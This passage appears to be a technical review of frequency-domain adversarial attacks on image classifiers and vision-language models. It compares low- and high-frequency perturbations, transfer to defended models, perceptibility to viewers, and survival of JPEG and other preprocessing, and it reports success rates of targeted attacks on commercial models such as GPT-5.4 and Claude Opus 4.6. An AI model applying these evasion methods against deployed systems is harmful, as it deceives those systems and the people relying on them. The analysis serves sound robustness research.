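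Several of these defences fail because they mainly disrupt fine noise. A median filter barely changes a smooth slope, because the median of a small neighbourhood is close to the value at its centre. Shifting an image by 2 pixels inverts a wave with a 4-pixel period, but leaves a wave with a 20-pixel period 81% correlated with its original position. Random shifts and resizing can therefore scramble fine noise while leaving slow waves mostly in place. The noise remover had probably learned to remove the kind of noise that ordinary attacks produce.

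Low-frequency perturbations computed on one model did not make a different, defended model output the chosen label, even with changes of up to 32 levels. Targeted transfer requires the two models to share both a weakness and a direction that leads to the same wrong answer, and smoothing the perturbation did not produce such a direction.

### Restriction only hurts on CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, attacking the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with ten steps of projected gradient descent and a limit of 8 levels.

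| Frequencies kept per axis | Share of weights | White-box | Transfer from an adversarially trained network | Transfer from an undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The white-box attack succeeded less often as they removed more frequencies. The last column is weak evidence about the effect of frequency, because the network mislabels 12.9% of unaltered test images. If the success rates include those errors, perturbations from the undefended network hardly worked at any setting.

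Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to image size, arguing that 32-pixel images don't have a rich enough spectrum for the restriction to matter. Their argument is quite strong when frequency is measured in cycles per image. A 32-pixel image can't contain a wave of more than 15.5 cycles along one axis, which is also the upper limit of the smallest ImageNet low mask. By that measure, even the unrestricted CIFAR-10 attack is a low-frequency attack. Keeping four frequencies per axis leaves only waves of up to 1.5 cycles.

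Besides image size, the two tests differed in how the networks were trained. The CIFAR-10 network had trained against the same kind of attack that Sharma and colleagues used to test it, while many of the ImageNet network's training examples came from other models. Sharma and colleagues also tried only the low-frequency mask on CIFAR-10. The table shows that restricting the attack to low frequencies makes it less successful, but another band of the same size might have done even worse. Maiya and colleagues compared single bands on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and found that low frequencies worked best.

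### Why adversarial training leaves a gap

Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness of the ImageNet defences and don't choose between them. Adversarial training may rarely produce low-frequency perturbations, so the model never learns to resist them, or it may be inherently harder to make a model robust at low frequencies.

The ImageNet network's training method supports the first explanation. Many of its adversarial examples came from fixed models, and ordinary attacks on undefended ImageNet models produce mostly high-frequency patterns. Because the fixed models don't change as the new network learns, their examples don't shift towards its remaining weaknesses. The other examples came from attacks on the network itself, but these used a single gradient step, which is a weak search. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on stronger, multi-step attacks against itself. Yin and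 colleagues found that such attacks shift towards low frequencies on an adversarially trained network, so this kind of training should include more low-frequency examples as it goes on.

This could also explain part of the difference between the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results. Attacking an ImageNet network with the same kind of training as the CIFAR-10 network would have tested this, but Sharma and colleagues did not include such a network.

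Training on low-frequency adversarial examples also seems to protect models against them. Maiya and colleagues found that models trained this way resist low-frequency perturbations well, and SmoothFool's success rate fell sharply against a network trained on perturbations of the same smoothness. Both results suggest that low-frequency attacks are not intrinsically hard to defend against. Maiya and colleagues also found that adversarial training on ImageNet improved robustness across the frequency spectrum.

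Yin and colleagues' fog experiment gives some support to the second explanation, because training on fog-like noise made a network worse on foggy images. A model can discard fine noise without losing much useful information, but to resist a gradual change in shading across an image, it has to ignore that change while still using the shading that helps it recognise objects.

On balance, a lack of suitable training examples better explains why small, optimised perturbations like those of Sharma and colleagues succeed. Intrinsic difficulty may matter more for large changes such as fog. Both explanations can be true, since a model might learn to resist low-frequency attacks but lose more accuracy in the process.

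Sharma and colleagues also suggested that a model relying on low frequencies might resist invisible attacks without adversarial training, because they had found their low-frequency perturbations visible. Bernhard and colleagues later found that pushing models towards low frequencies helped on images of house numbers but not, on its own, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet photographs.

### A norm that chooses no band in advance

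The defences in the 2019 study are now old. Studies of four attacks from 2025 and 2026 provide newer evidence on defended and unseen models, but none repeats the comparison of equal-sized masks.

The most recent is a September 2026 attack by Kouni and colleagues, who object to choosing high or low frequencies by assumption and write that it is still unclear whether attacks should rely on particular frequencies. Their attack uses a *Gabor frame*, a large collection of short wave patterns, each with its own position and frequency. There are more patterns than the image has dimensions, so they overlap and the same perturbation can be described in many ways.

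Kouni and colleagues use the frame to define a new measure of size:

$$\|\delta\|_M=\sqrt{\delta^{\mathsf T}M\delta},\qquad M=\Psi^{*}D\,\Psi.$$

The rows of $\Psi$ are the wave patterns, $\Psi^{*}$ is its conjugate transpose, and $D$ gives less weight to patterns that overlap heavily with others. To increase the loss, the attack steps in the direction $M^{-1}g$ instead of $g$, which favours changes that are small under the new norm, whatever their frequency. It takes 20 steps and brings the perturbation back inside the norm bound after each one.

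They tested it on RobustBench, a public collection of defended models, and on ordinary pretrained models. Some of the RobustBench models combined adversarial training with other defences, such as smoothing and removing weak internal signals. The baselines were AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks for measuring robustness, and a version of projected gradient descent that works in the Fourier domain. Both had maximum-norm bounds of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives average success when the source and target models differed.

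| Attack | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, defended | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor frame | 74.5% | 63.4% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
| AutoAttack | 33.6% | 30.9% | 90.1% | 44.4% |
| Fourier attack | 32.8% | 32.1% | 74.2% | 46.0% |

The Gabor attack transferred to defended models about twice as often as either baseline. It did about as well as AutoAttack when the source and target were the same model, so its advantage was in transfer. AutoAttack is a fairly easy baseline to beat on transfer, because it is designed to find failures of the model it attacks. A momentum attack would have been a more suitable baseline.

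The attacks also had different limits on perturbation size. A maximum-norm bound defines a cube of allowed perturbations, while the Gabor norm defines an ellipsoid. Kouni and colleagues matched the volumes of these two sets, but sets of equal volume can allow perturbations of very different sizes. In two dimensions, for example, an ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 0.1 has the same area as a circle of radius 1, but it allows changes ten times as large in one direction. The Gabor attack is designed to move along the long axes, so some of its advantage may come from larger perturbations.

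The Gabor attack's success rates also barely depended on the bound. When Kouni and colleagues doubled every bound, its success on defended models went from 63.4% to 63.5% on ImageNet and from 85.1% to 83.8% on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack's success rose from 30.9% to 41.6% on ImageNet and from 44.4% to 64.9% on CIFAR-100. The smaller Gabor bound may already have allowed nearly every change that was useful for transfer. Kouni and colleagues report structural similarity scores for example images, on which their attack did slightly better than the baselines, but the typical size of its perturbations can't be determined from these scores.

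The results partly support their doubts about fixed bands. Working in the Fourier domain brought little benefit over AutoAttack, so a frequency transform alone is not enough. But they did not run their attack with only low or only high frequencies, so a low-frequency attack might still do well on the same defended models.

### A low-frequency limit inside a diffusion model

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, an August 2026 paper, do set a low-frequency limit, but they apply it inside an image generator. Their attack uses Stable Diffusion, a model that produces pictures by removing noise step by step. It has no norm bound. Instead, it adds a penalty for LPIPS, the computed measure of visual difference, and works as follows:

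1. Compress the photograph into the generator's latent space.
2. Run the generator backwards for 20 of its 50 steps, which turns the compressed photograph partly into noise.
3. Split the result into one low-frequency band and three high-frequency bands with a wavelet transform.
4. Add a perturbation to the low band only.
5. Run the generator forwards again and decode the result into an image.

The attack repeats the last two steps 20 times, using gradients from a surrogate classifier to improve the perturbation. The low band holds a quarter of the latent values. The generator can turn a smooth change in the latent space into new edges and textures, so this band is not equivalent to a low-frequency subspace of pixels.

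Pan and colleagues chose this band because it kept the shapes of objects when the team deleted everything else. The high bands lost their recognisable content as the number of noise steps grew. The team expected changes to shapes to transfer between models better than changes to fine detail.

The experiments used 1,000 photographs and four surrogate models. The adversarial images made with each surrogate were tested on ten other undefended models. The baselines included pixel-based attacks and four other diffusion attacks.

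| Surrogate | Best pixel-based attack | Best other diffusion attack | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.7% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | 32.6% | 36.7% | 37.6% |
| Swin-B | 55.1% | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixer-B | 30.9% | 55.2% | 56.6% |

The paper's averages for Inception v3 include the surrogate, so the table uses averages recomputed from the paper's results for the other ten models. The new attack beat the next-best diffusion attack with every surrogate, but only by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. The target models mislabel about 11% of the unaltered photographs, and these errors contribute to every success rate.

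Pan and colleagues ran an ablation to measure the effect of the low-frequency limit. They tested the attack with and without the limit, both with and without the memory-saving version of the generator, the paper's other main contribution.

| Version | Average success | LPIPS | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
| Low-frequency limit only | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
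| Memory saving only | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| Both | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

The limit lowered success by 2.7 points in one comparison and 2.3 in the other, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the limit improves transfer. The limit did improve LPIPS, so the attack succeeded less often but made a smaller measured change. To find out whether the smaller change justifies the lower success, the researchers would have to weaken the unrestricted version until both had the same LPIPS score and then compare success.

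The ablation is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' finding that low frequencies do not improve transfer between undefended models, though the result could differ for defended models. With Mixer-B as the surrogate, the full attack fooled four adversarially trained models on 62.8% of images, compared with 61.0% for the best other diffusion attack and 29.5% for a pixel-based attack. Since a diffusion attack without the low-frequency limit did almost as well, most of the advantage over pixel-based attacks probably comes from using an image generator.

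The full attack did hold up better than the others against *purification*, a defence that processes an image to remove any perturbation before classification. Its success rate on Mixer-B was 96.4% without a defence and fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points across four purification defences. The next-best attack lost 13.5 points, and one pixel-based attack lost 50.1. Confining the perturbation to low frequencies could plausibly help it survive purification, much as it helped against preprocessing in 2019. But Pan and colleagues ran the ablation only on undefended models, so the size of that effect is unknown.

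### High frequencies as a guide to what to attack

Luo, Ge and Wang (2025) argue in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* that attacks should use high frequencies as well as low ones. In their view, low frequencies hold most of a photograph's recognisable content, but convolutional networks also depend heavily on high-frequency textures and edges. An attack that concentrates on one range leaves the other intact for the target model to use.

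Their method is a *feature-level attack*. It changes the signals in one of the surrogate's middle layers instead of directly raising the final loss. The attacker first makes 30 altered copies of the photograph and averages their gradients at that layer to estimate which signals matter most for the correct label. The attacker then searches for a perturbation that suppresses those signals.

Luo and colleagues replace about a tenth of the blocks in a 5-by-5 grid on each copy with blocks from another photograph, which disturbs the content. They also take the copy's cosine transform, rotate the grid of weights by a random angle, and add 40% of the rotated grid to the original grid, which disturbs low and high frequencies together. Both changes affect only the copies. The final perturbation can use any frequency and is limited to 16 grey levels.

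With Inception v3 as the surrogate, these are the average success rates on four undefended networks and three adversarially trained ones, calculated from the results for each network:

| How the copies are altered | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| No copies, ordinary momentum attack | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| Replaced blocks | 64.6% | 27.2% |
| Rotated frequencies | 74.9% | 42.1% |
| Both | 81.8% | 45.3% |

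Disturbing the frequencies helped more than replacing blocks, especially against adversarially trained networks. But much of the improvement over the first row comes from switching to a feature-level attack, and the new copies add only a small gain. In the main comparison, the new method reached success rates of 82.5% on undefended networks and 44.4% on adversarially trained ones, while earlier feature-level attacks that did not alter the spectrum reached up to 80.0% and 43.4%.

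The case for high frequencies in particular is even weaker, because the rotation disturbs the whole spectrum. In a preliminary test, Luo and colleagues added noise only to a square of weights at the high-frequency corner and found that transfer improved as the square grew from 40 to 240 weights per side. But the largest square included frequencies as low as about 30 cycles per image, so the improvement may have come from the middle frequencies.

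Their tests also included three of the four preprocessing defences that Sharma and colleagues used. The attack succeeded on 24.1% of images against the trained noise remover, 34.5% against random resizing and padding, and 44.8% against shifts and rotations. These rates were 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher than those of the earlier feature-level attacks. The baselines included no low-frequency attack, so the comparison does not reflect the old defences' particular weakness to smooth perturbations.

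### Closed vision-language models

Commercial vision-language models are a harder target, because the attacker doesn't know which image encoder they use or what preprocessing they apply. In May 2026, Yuan and colleagues tried to make several of these models describe one photograph as if it were another. Their attack combined high frequencies in the goal with low frequencies in the search. They computed each perturbation over 300 steps on three versions of CLIP, with a limit of 16 levels, and used 1,000 pairs of photographs.

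The high-frequency part concerns the encoder's features, not the pixels. CLIP divides an image into patches and produces a list of numbers for each. Yuan and colleagues apply a cosine transform along the sequence of patches, discard the slowest variations and match the strongest of the rest to those of the target photograph. A high frequency along this sequence can be a low frequency in the image. In an encoder with 14 patches per row, a pattern that goes through one cycle from left to right repeats 14 times along the sequence, so it falls well inside the high band even though it would be one of the slowest waves in pixels.

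The low-frequency part is the gradual filter on the pixel gradient described earlier. The table compares the two parts with M-Attack-V2, the strongest earlier attack in the study. Yuan and colleagues ran that attack without its usual step of retrieving extra images similar to the target, so it may be weaker here than in its original form.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
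| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| High-frequency goal only | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| Low-pass filter only | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |
| Both | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |

Either part alone helped considerably on Claude, but nearly all of the gain on GPT-5.4 required both. Turning on the models' reasoning modes made little difference. The full attack also outperformed M-Attack-V2 on five of six open models, by up to 12.7 points on Kimi K2.5, but scored 2.2 points lower on Gemma 3.

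These results show that targeted transfer, which failed in the tests of Sharma and colleagues, is now possible at half the maximum change they allowed. The goals differ slightly, since a description only has to resemble that of the target photograph, whereas a classifier had to output one exact label. The progress comes mainly from matching features across several surrogates, as M-Attack-V2 already succeeded on 38% to 65% of pairs without the frequency filter. Success still depends heavily on the size of the change. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, average success on the three models in the table was 4.0% with a limit of 4 levels, 28.3% with 8 and 60.0% with 16.

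Moving the start of the high band from the 5th frequency to the 20th changed the high-frequency goal's average success by less than a percentage point. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the useful frequencies are clearly separate from the slow ones. It could also mean that the threshold hardly matters, since the attack always picks the strongest frequencies above it. Matching the slow variations instead would have been a better test.

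They tested the low-pass filter on 100 pairs and six models, varying the exponent $p$, which sets how quickly the filter weakens higher frequencies. The middle column, calculated from their formula, gives the frequency at which the filter halves a horizontal wave's weight.

| $p$ | Half weight at, in cycles per image | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 62.8% |
| 0.5 | never | 60.5% |
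| 1.0 | 79 | 65.0% |
| 1.5 | 59 | 69.0% |
| 2.0 | 46 | 63.0% |
| 2.5 | 38 | 57.0% |
| 3.0 | 33 | 53.5% |

With so few pairs, differences of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance, but the decline at high exponents is clear. Moderate filtering helped, but the strongest filter made the attack 9 points worse than no filter. That filter still keeps about three quarters of the weight of a horizontal wave at 14 cycles per image, which is roughly the cutoff of the subspace at $r=1/8$. If the trend continues, confining an attack to that subspace would make it less successful against these models.

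## Attacks that avoid low frequencies in order to stay invisible

An attacker who has to deceive people as well as a model may do better to avoid low frequencies. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, accept that low-frequency perturbations work especially well against defended models but consider them too easy to see. They think people notice changes to smooth areas and basic shapes but rarely notice changes to edges and texture, so they try to keep their perturbations in the high frequencies.

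The visibility thresholds described earlier suggest that a perturbation is harder to see when it uses the finest diagonal waves instead of low frequencies. This doesn't hold for every wave above the low band, because people see middle frequencies best.

### One pattern for many photographs

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance, since the same pattern works on most photographs. The attacker usually goes through a set of training photographs, finds the change each one still needs to be misclassified, adds that change to the pattern and clips every pixel of the pattern to the norm bound.

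Deng and Karam follow the same procedure but clip cosine weights instead of pixels. The limit for each weight in an 8-by-8 block is the doubled visibility threshold given earlier. To attack one band at a time, they set the limits for waves outside that band to zero. Their low band contains the waves whose two indices add up to 3 or less, the middle band those with sums from 4 to 10, and the high band the rest.

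They computed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. The ordinary universal attack had a limit of 10 grey levels. These are the shares of photographs whose label changed:

| Network | Ordinary attack | Middle band | Middle and high | All frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 84.8% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| VGG-19 | 86.6% | 86.0% | 90.3% | 94.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
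| ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 83.1% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| Inception v3 | 55.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

On ResNet-50, the middle band alone succeeded much more often than either the low or the high band, and slightly more often than the ordinary attack. The middle and high bands together reached a 91.7% success rate, and Deng and Karam call the resulting change nearly imperceptible. The low band mostly left colour artefacts, while the other two left faint textures visible in close-ups. Adding the low band to the other two raised the success rate on every network but made the pattern about as visible as the ordinary attack's.

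Leaving out low frequencies did not reduce how often the patterns transferred between networks. Across the 20 pairs of different networks, patterns from the middle and high bands succeeded on an average of 60.5% of photographs, compared with 59.2% for patterns from all frequencies and 50.0% for ordinary patterns.

### Unequal limits for each band

These results are weaker evidence about frequency than they seem, because Deng and Karam's limits allow much larger changes in some bands than in others. The table gives the largest root-mean-square change possible in each band, calculated from those limits.

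| Band | Weights per block | Largest change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 6.7 |
| Middle | 44 | 13.7 |
| High | 10 | 17.9 |
| Middle and high | 54 | 22.5 |
| Ordinary attack | 64 | 10.0 |

The actual patterns were smaller because many of the higher-frequency weights stayed well below their limits, but the middle band still had over four times as many weights as the low band and allowed a change twice as large. The high band allowed a larger change than the middle band, so size alone can't explain the middle band's lead over it, but the number of weights might. Sharma and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving every band the same number of weights.

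Many of the low-frequency weights ended up at their limits. Deng and Karam infer that the best values lay beyond the limits, so clipping weakened the attack. The low-band attack might have succeeded more often with looser limits, but its colour artefacts would probably have been worse.

The artefacts probably appear because the thresholds describe sensitivity to brightness only, so a limit that hides a gradual change in brightness can still allow a visible tint.

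The limits don't guarantee that changes in brightness are invisible either. Each limit applies to a single wave, but the pattern combines up to 54 waves in each of 784 blocks. If the fourth-root rule of Ahumada and colleagues holds for that many blocks, a wave that appears in all of them becomes visible at about a fifth of the amplitude it would need in a single block. Deng and Karam support their claim of "nearly imperceptible" with example images, not a test on viewers.

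Their "middle" band is also fairly high for human vision. On the screen they assume, it runs from about 6 to 16 cycles per degree, while human sensitivity peaks at 5.4. So their results support using frequencies above that peak more than they support using middle frequencies in general.

### Thresholds adapted to the photograph

Deng and Karam use the same limits for every photograph. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, calculate thresholds separately for each block, which allows larger changes where the photograph hides them better. Theirs is a transfer attack, and it updates the cosine weights $X$ with

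$$X_{t+1}=X_t+\frac{\beta}{T}\,J\odot G_t.$$

Here $J$ contains the thresholds, $G_t$ is the surrogate's gradient with respect to the weights, $T$ is the number of steps and $\beta$ sets the strength. The operator $\odot$ multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's threshold.

This update uses the thresholds only to scale the steps, although Wang and colleagues present them as bounds. A weight with a large gradient can therefore move past its threshold, especially with the $\beta$ values of 6 to 50 used in the main tests.

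They added the thresholds to three existing attacks and chose $\beta$ so that average success roughly matched that of the original attack limited to 14 levels. The surrogate was Inception v3, and the targets were three ordinary and three adversarially trained networks. Ten volunteers saw each altered photograph beside the original for two seconds and rated it from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible).

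| Attack | Success, ordinary networks | Success, adversarially trained | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign step | 33.5% | 22.0% | 1.79 |
| The same with thresholds | 28.4% | 31.2% | 3.79 |
| Momentum | 49.2% | 28.0% | 2.12 |
| The same with thresholds | 42.3% | 36.7% | 3.80 |
| Momentum with randomly altered inputs | 66.9% | 32.1% | 2.15 |
| The same with thresholds | 55.2% | 45.8% | 3.58 |

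The ratings improved a lot but stayed below 4, the score for slight distortion. The volunteers therefore still noticed something in a typical image, even though Wang and colleagues describe the results as almost imperceptible. A version that applied visibility thresholds to pixels instead of to cosine weights had ratings of only 2.9 to 3.2.

FSIMc, a computed similarity score where 1 means identical, agreed with the volunteers' judgments. Cosine thresholds raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92 for the strongest attack. When Wang and colleagues weakened the original attacks until their FSIMc scores matched those of the versions with cosine thresholds, the cosine versions succeeded 10 to 13 percentage points more often.

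Although the averages match, the thresholds made every attack less effective against ordinary networks and more effective against adversarially trained ones. This attack doesn't exclude low frequencies, and low-frequency waves can have high thresholds, so it may have exploited the low-frequency weakness that Sharma and colleagues found in adversarially trained networks. Testing one frequency band at a time would show whether it did.

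### Removing detail instead of adding a pattern

*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) attacks a model by discarding some of the information in a photograph. Like a JPEG encoder, it divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and rounds each cosine weight to a multiple of a step size. With a step of 20, a weight of 43 becomes 40 and a weight of 7 becomes 0.

AdvDrop starts every step size at 1 and uses the model's gradient to decide which ones to enlarge. Ordinary rounding gives no useful gradient, because a slightly larger step usually leaves the rounded value almost unchanged or makes it jump. The attack therefore starts with a smooth approximation to rounding and gradually sharpens it into a staircase. With ordinary rounding throughout, the attack succeeded on only 5% of images.

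Duan and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 photographs that ResNet-50 labelled correctly. When step sizes could grow by up to 20, untargeted attacks succeeded on 98.6% of images and targeted ones on 97.2%. When the limit was 100, the rates were 100% and 99.95%, and the image files shrank by an average of 36%.

AdvDrop can alter any frequency, but it tended to remove more high-frequency than low-frequency information, even though the classifier depended most on low frequencies. Deleting the low frequencies from the photographs cut accuracy from 100% to 30%, while deleting the middle or high frequencies cut it only to 84% and 87% respectively.

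AdvDrop's images were closer to the originals than those from projected gradient descent, as measured by LPIPS, a computed measure of visual difference. However, Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that rounding the image block by block leaves visible artefacts (*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks*, 2022).

### A penalty on the coarse image

Luo and colleagues discourage low-frequency changes with a penalty instead of banning them. Their attack changes the features that a network computes just before it chooses a label. It makes them less like the original photograph's features and more like those of the least similar photograph in the same batch. The penalty is

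$$\lambda\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_1,$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of absolute values and $\phi$ keeps only the low-frequency part of a wavelet transform. With the simple Haar wavelet they use, $\phi$ replaces every 2-by-2 square of pixels with its average. Raising two pixels in a square by 4 levels and lowering the other two by 4 therefore costs nothing, but raising all four by 1 level does.

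The penalised range is much wider than most of the "low" bands in earlier sections. In a 224-pixel image it extends to roughly 56 cycles, or about 8 cycles per degree on the screen Deng and Karam assume, so it includes the frequencies people see best as well as lower ones.

Luo and colleagues ran untargeted white-box attacks on ResNet-50. The table includes FID, a score that compares the network features of two sets of images. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

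| Attack | Success rate | FID | Share of squared change at low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.98% | 45.5 | 32% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.27% | 12.1 | 44% |
| AdvDrop | 99.76% | 11.3 | 38% |
| Feature attack, no penalty | 98.56% | 4.6 | 45% |
| Feature attack with penalty | 98.01% | 3.9 | 3% |

The last column is a rough calculation that divides the paper's figure for low-frequency change by its figure for total change. Both figures seem to be squared norms, because some exceed the largest norm that the attack's bound allows. If so, the full attack's typical change is about 0.9 grey levels.

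The penalty almost eliminated low-frequency changes and lowered the success rate by half a percentage point. The drop can be larger. At one weaker attack setting on CIFAR-10, raising the penalty's weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 cut the success rate from 82% to 61%. Most of the improvement in FID over the Carlini–Wagner attack was present without the penalty, so it came from attacking features.

Which attack seems less visible also depends on the score used. An attack designed to minimise perceived colour differences had a worse FID (11.6) but a smaller colour difference (91 compared with 124).

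Chen and colleagues compared the penalty and AdvDrop with their own attack, which uses an invertible network to exchange information between the photograph and a learned target image. It also discourages low-frequency changes, by giving them twice the weight of changes in each high-frequency band. These are the results on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Success rate | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | FID |
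|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 100% | 0.977 | 0.064 | 9.7 |
| Wavelet penalty | 99.8% | 0.991 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| Invertible network | 100% | 0.996 | 0.012 | 1.6 |

AdvDrop's task was harder here because it had to produce the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability, while the attack with the wavelet penalty could produce any wrong label. The scores also vary between laboratories. For targeted AdvDrop attacks on CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues report an FID of 16.5 and Chen and colleagues report 123, although both used a ResNet-20 with the same error rate.

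### Vision-language models

*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, July 2025) applies the same reasoning to models that answer questions about images. The researchers left out low frequencies because they found that changes there were perceptible. They show magnified examples of this, but give no measurements and tested no viewers.

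The query attack uses only the model's text output. In each round it adds several random noise patterns to a chosen band of the image's Fourier transform, queries the model with each version and keeps the one that moves the answer furthest in the desired direction. It stops after at most five rounds.

In the first task, which was to judge how real an image looked, the attack used the highest 15% of the frequency range. Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, judged 90.8% of real photographs to be real before the attack and 86.6% after it. The share of AI-generated images it judged real rose from 82.8% to 86.8%. The effect was much larger for some other combinations. BLIP-2, an older model, judged 78% of one set of real photographs to be real before the attack and 23% after it.

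The attack on image captions used a narrow band halfway up the frequency range, aiming to reduce the CLIP similarity between the old and new captions to 0.5. On Qwen2-VL-7B, similarity fell on average by only 0.17 for real photographs and 0.15 for generated images. High-frequency noise chosen for the other task still lowered it by 0.13 and 0.09, so the middle band had only a small advantage.

The middle band may not be harder to see than the low frequencies they left out. If the top of their range is the highest frequency possible along one axis, a wave in the middle band repeats every four pixels. On Deng and Karam's screen, that is about 8 cycles per degree, where the threshold formula puts visibility close to its peak.

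### Whether the perturbations survive processing

The main objection to all these attacks is that the changes people find hardest to see are also the easiest to destroy, since compression, resizing and denoising mostly remove fine detail. By contrast, the low-frequency attacks of Sharma and colleagues remained almost as effective against the leading preprocessing defences of 2017 as they were without them.

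Comparing Deng and Karam's limits with JPEG's default rounding steps for brightness shows how serious this could be. If a photograph's own weight for a wave is zero, JPEG erases any change smaller than half a rounding step. The table shows for how many weights the largest allowed change would survive.

| Band | Weights per block | Weights that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 8 |
| Middle | 44 | 2 |
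| High | 10 | 3 |

Actual losses would probably be smaller. Many weights in textured areas aren't zero, and even a small change can push one of these past a rounding boundary. Files saved at higher quality also use smaller steps, and with steps half as large, about half of the middle weights could survive.

The wavelet-penalty attack is particularly vulnerable to resizing. A program that halves an image by averaging the same 2-by-2 squares removes exactly the changes that the penalty does not restrict. Based on the shares in the earlier table, this would remove about 97% of the perturbation's squared size.

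None of these papers tested resizing, and only two tested compression:

| Paper | JPEG | Other processing |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and Karam | No | None |
| Wang and colleagues | No | None |
| Duan and colleagues | Yes | Feature squeezing and pixel deflection |
| Luo and colleagues | No | Coarser pixel values, on CIFAR-10 |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Coarser pixel values and purification |
| Vice and colleagues | No | None |

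Deng and Karam attacked networks protected by a defence that repairs the networks' internal signals. Their pattern cut the accuracy of a defended VGG-16 from 66.3% to 51.1%, while the ordinary attack cut it to 62.5%. But they used the version of their pattern that includes all frequencies, so the test doesn't show whether a pattern without low frequencies would do as well.

AdvDrop provides the best evidence against the reply. JPEG compression restored the correct label for fewer than 30% of AdvDrop's images at any quality setting, but at quality 30 it did so for most of the images altered by projected gradient descent. AdvDrop also succeeded at least 80% of the time against every preprocessing defence in the study, more than any other attack.

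This is partly because JPEG can round away a small added pattern but can't restore detail that AdvDrop has already removed. For example, if AdvDrop has rounded a weight to 40, JPEG with a step of 10 leaves it unchanged, because 40 is a multiple of 10. The comparison favours AdvDrop, however, because Duan and colleagues ran it at its strongest setting and limited the maximum-norm attacks to 4 grey levels.

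The evidence is more mixed for perturbations that add fine detail. Luo and colleagues found that their attack survived coarser pixel values on CIFAR-10, but coarsening pixel values isn't low-pass filtering. Chen and colleagues compared attacks at similar FID scores. Their own attack survived JPEG compression better than the others, while the wavelet-penalty attack held up better against coarser pixel values and one form of purification. Projected gradient descent was more robust than either, but its changes were much more visible.

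Luo and colleagues also tested 200 altered photographs on commercial image-labelling services, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 8 levels. Their attack succeeded on 18.7% of images on Microsoft's service, 38.0% on Tencent's and 36.6% on Baidu's, while AdvDrop succeeded on 16% to 18%. Some high-frequency perturbations can therefore survive a real service's processing. But the companies don't disclose their processing, so the failures could come from lost detail or from differences between the models.

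## Measured visibility of low-frequency perturbations

Most claims about how visible low-frequency perturbations are come from researchers looking at their own example images, and others rely on computed image-quality scores. Tests with viewers are better evidence, but few studies of low-frequency attacks include one, and none of those tests separates the effect of a perturbation's frequency from the effect of its size.

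### The researchers' own inspection

Guo and colleagues call their white-box perturbations imperceptible at every frequency ratio they show, and write that the smooth patterns are visible only when the perturbation is shown without the photograph. Sharma and colleagues, however, could see the perturbations in their own images, at a limit of 16 grey levels, whenever the mask kept 128 or fewer of the 299 frequencies along each axis. The changes preserved the label, since a standing woman still looked like a standing woman. They describe perturbations with no frequency restriction as imperceptible, even at a limit of 32 levels.

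The two groups' perturbation sizes are hard to compare because Sharma and colleagues limit the largest change, while Guo and colleagues report an average over all changes. A perturbation with a root-mean-square size of 2 levels can easily reach 7 or 8 at its strongest point, so comparing 2 with 16 exaggerates the difference between the largest changes and is a poor measure of the difference between typical ones.

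In a single gradient step of Sharma and colleagues' attack, every value moves by 16 levels before masking, following the sign of a low-frequency gradient. If the gradient's values are roughly normally distributed, at least $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the perturbation's squared size remains after masking, which leaves an estimated root-mean-square change of about 13 levels. After ten steps the change may be smaller, because some of the steps cancel out.

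| Perturbation | Frequencies kept per axis | Typical change, in grey levels | Researchers' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, white-box | 28 of 224 | 2.1 | Imperceptible |
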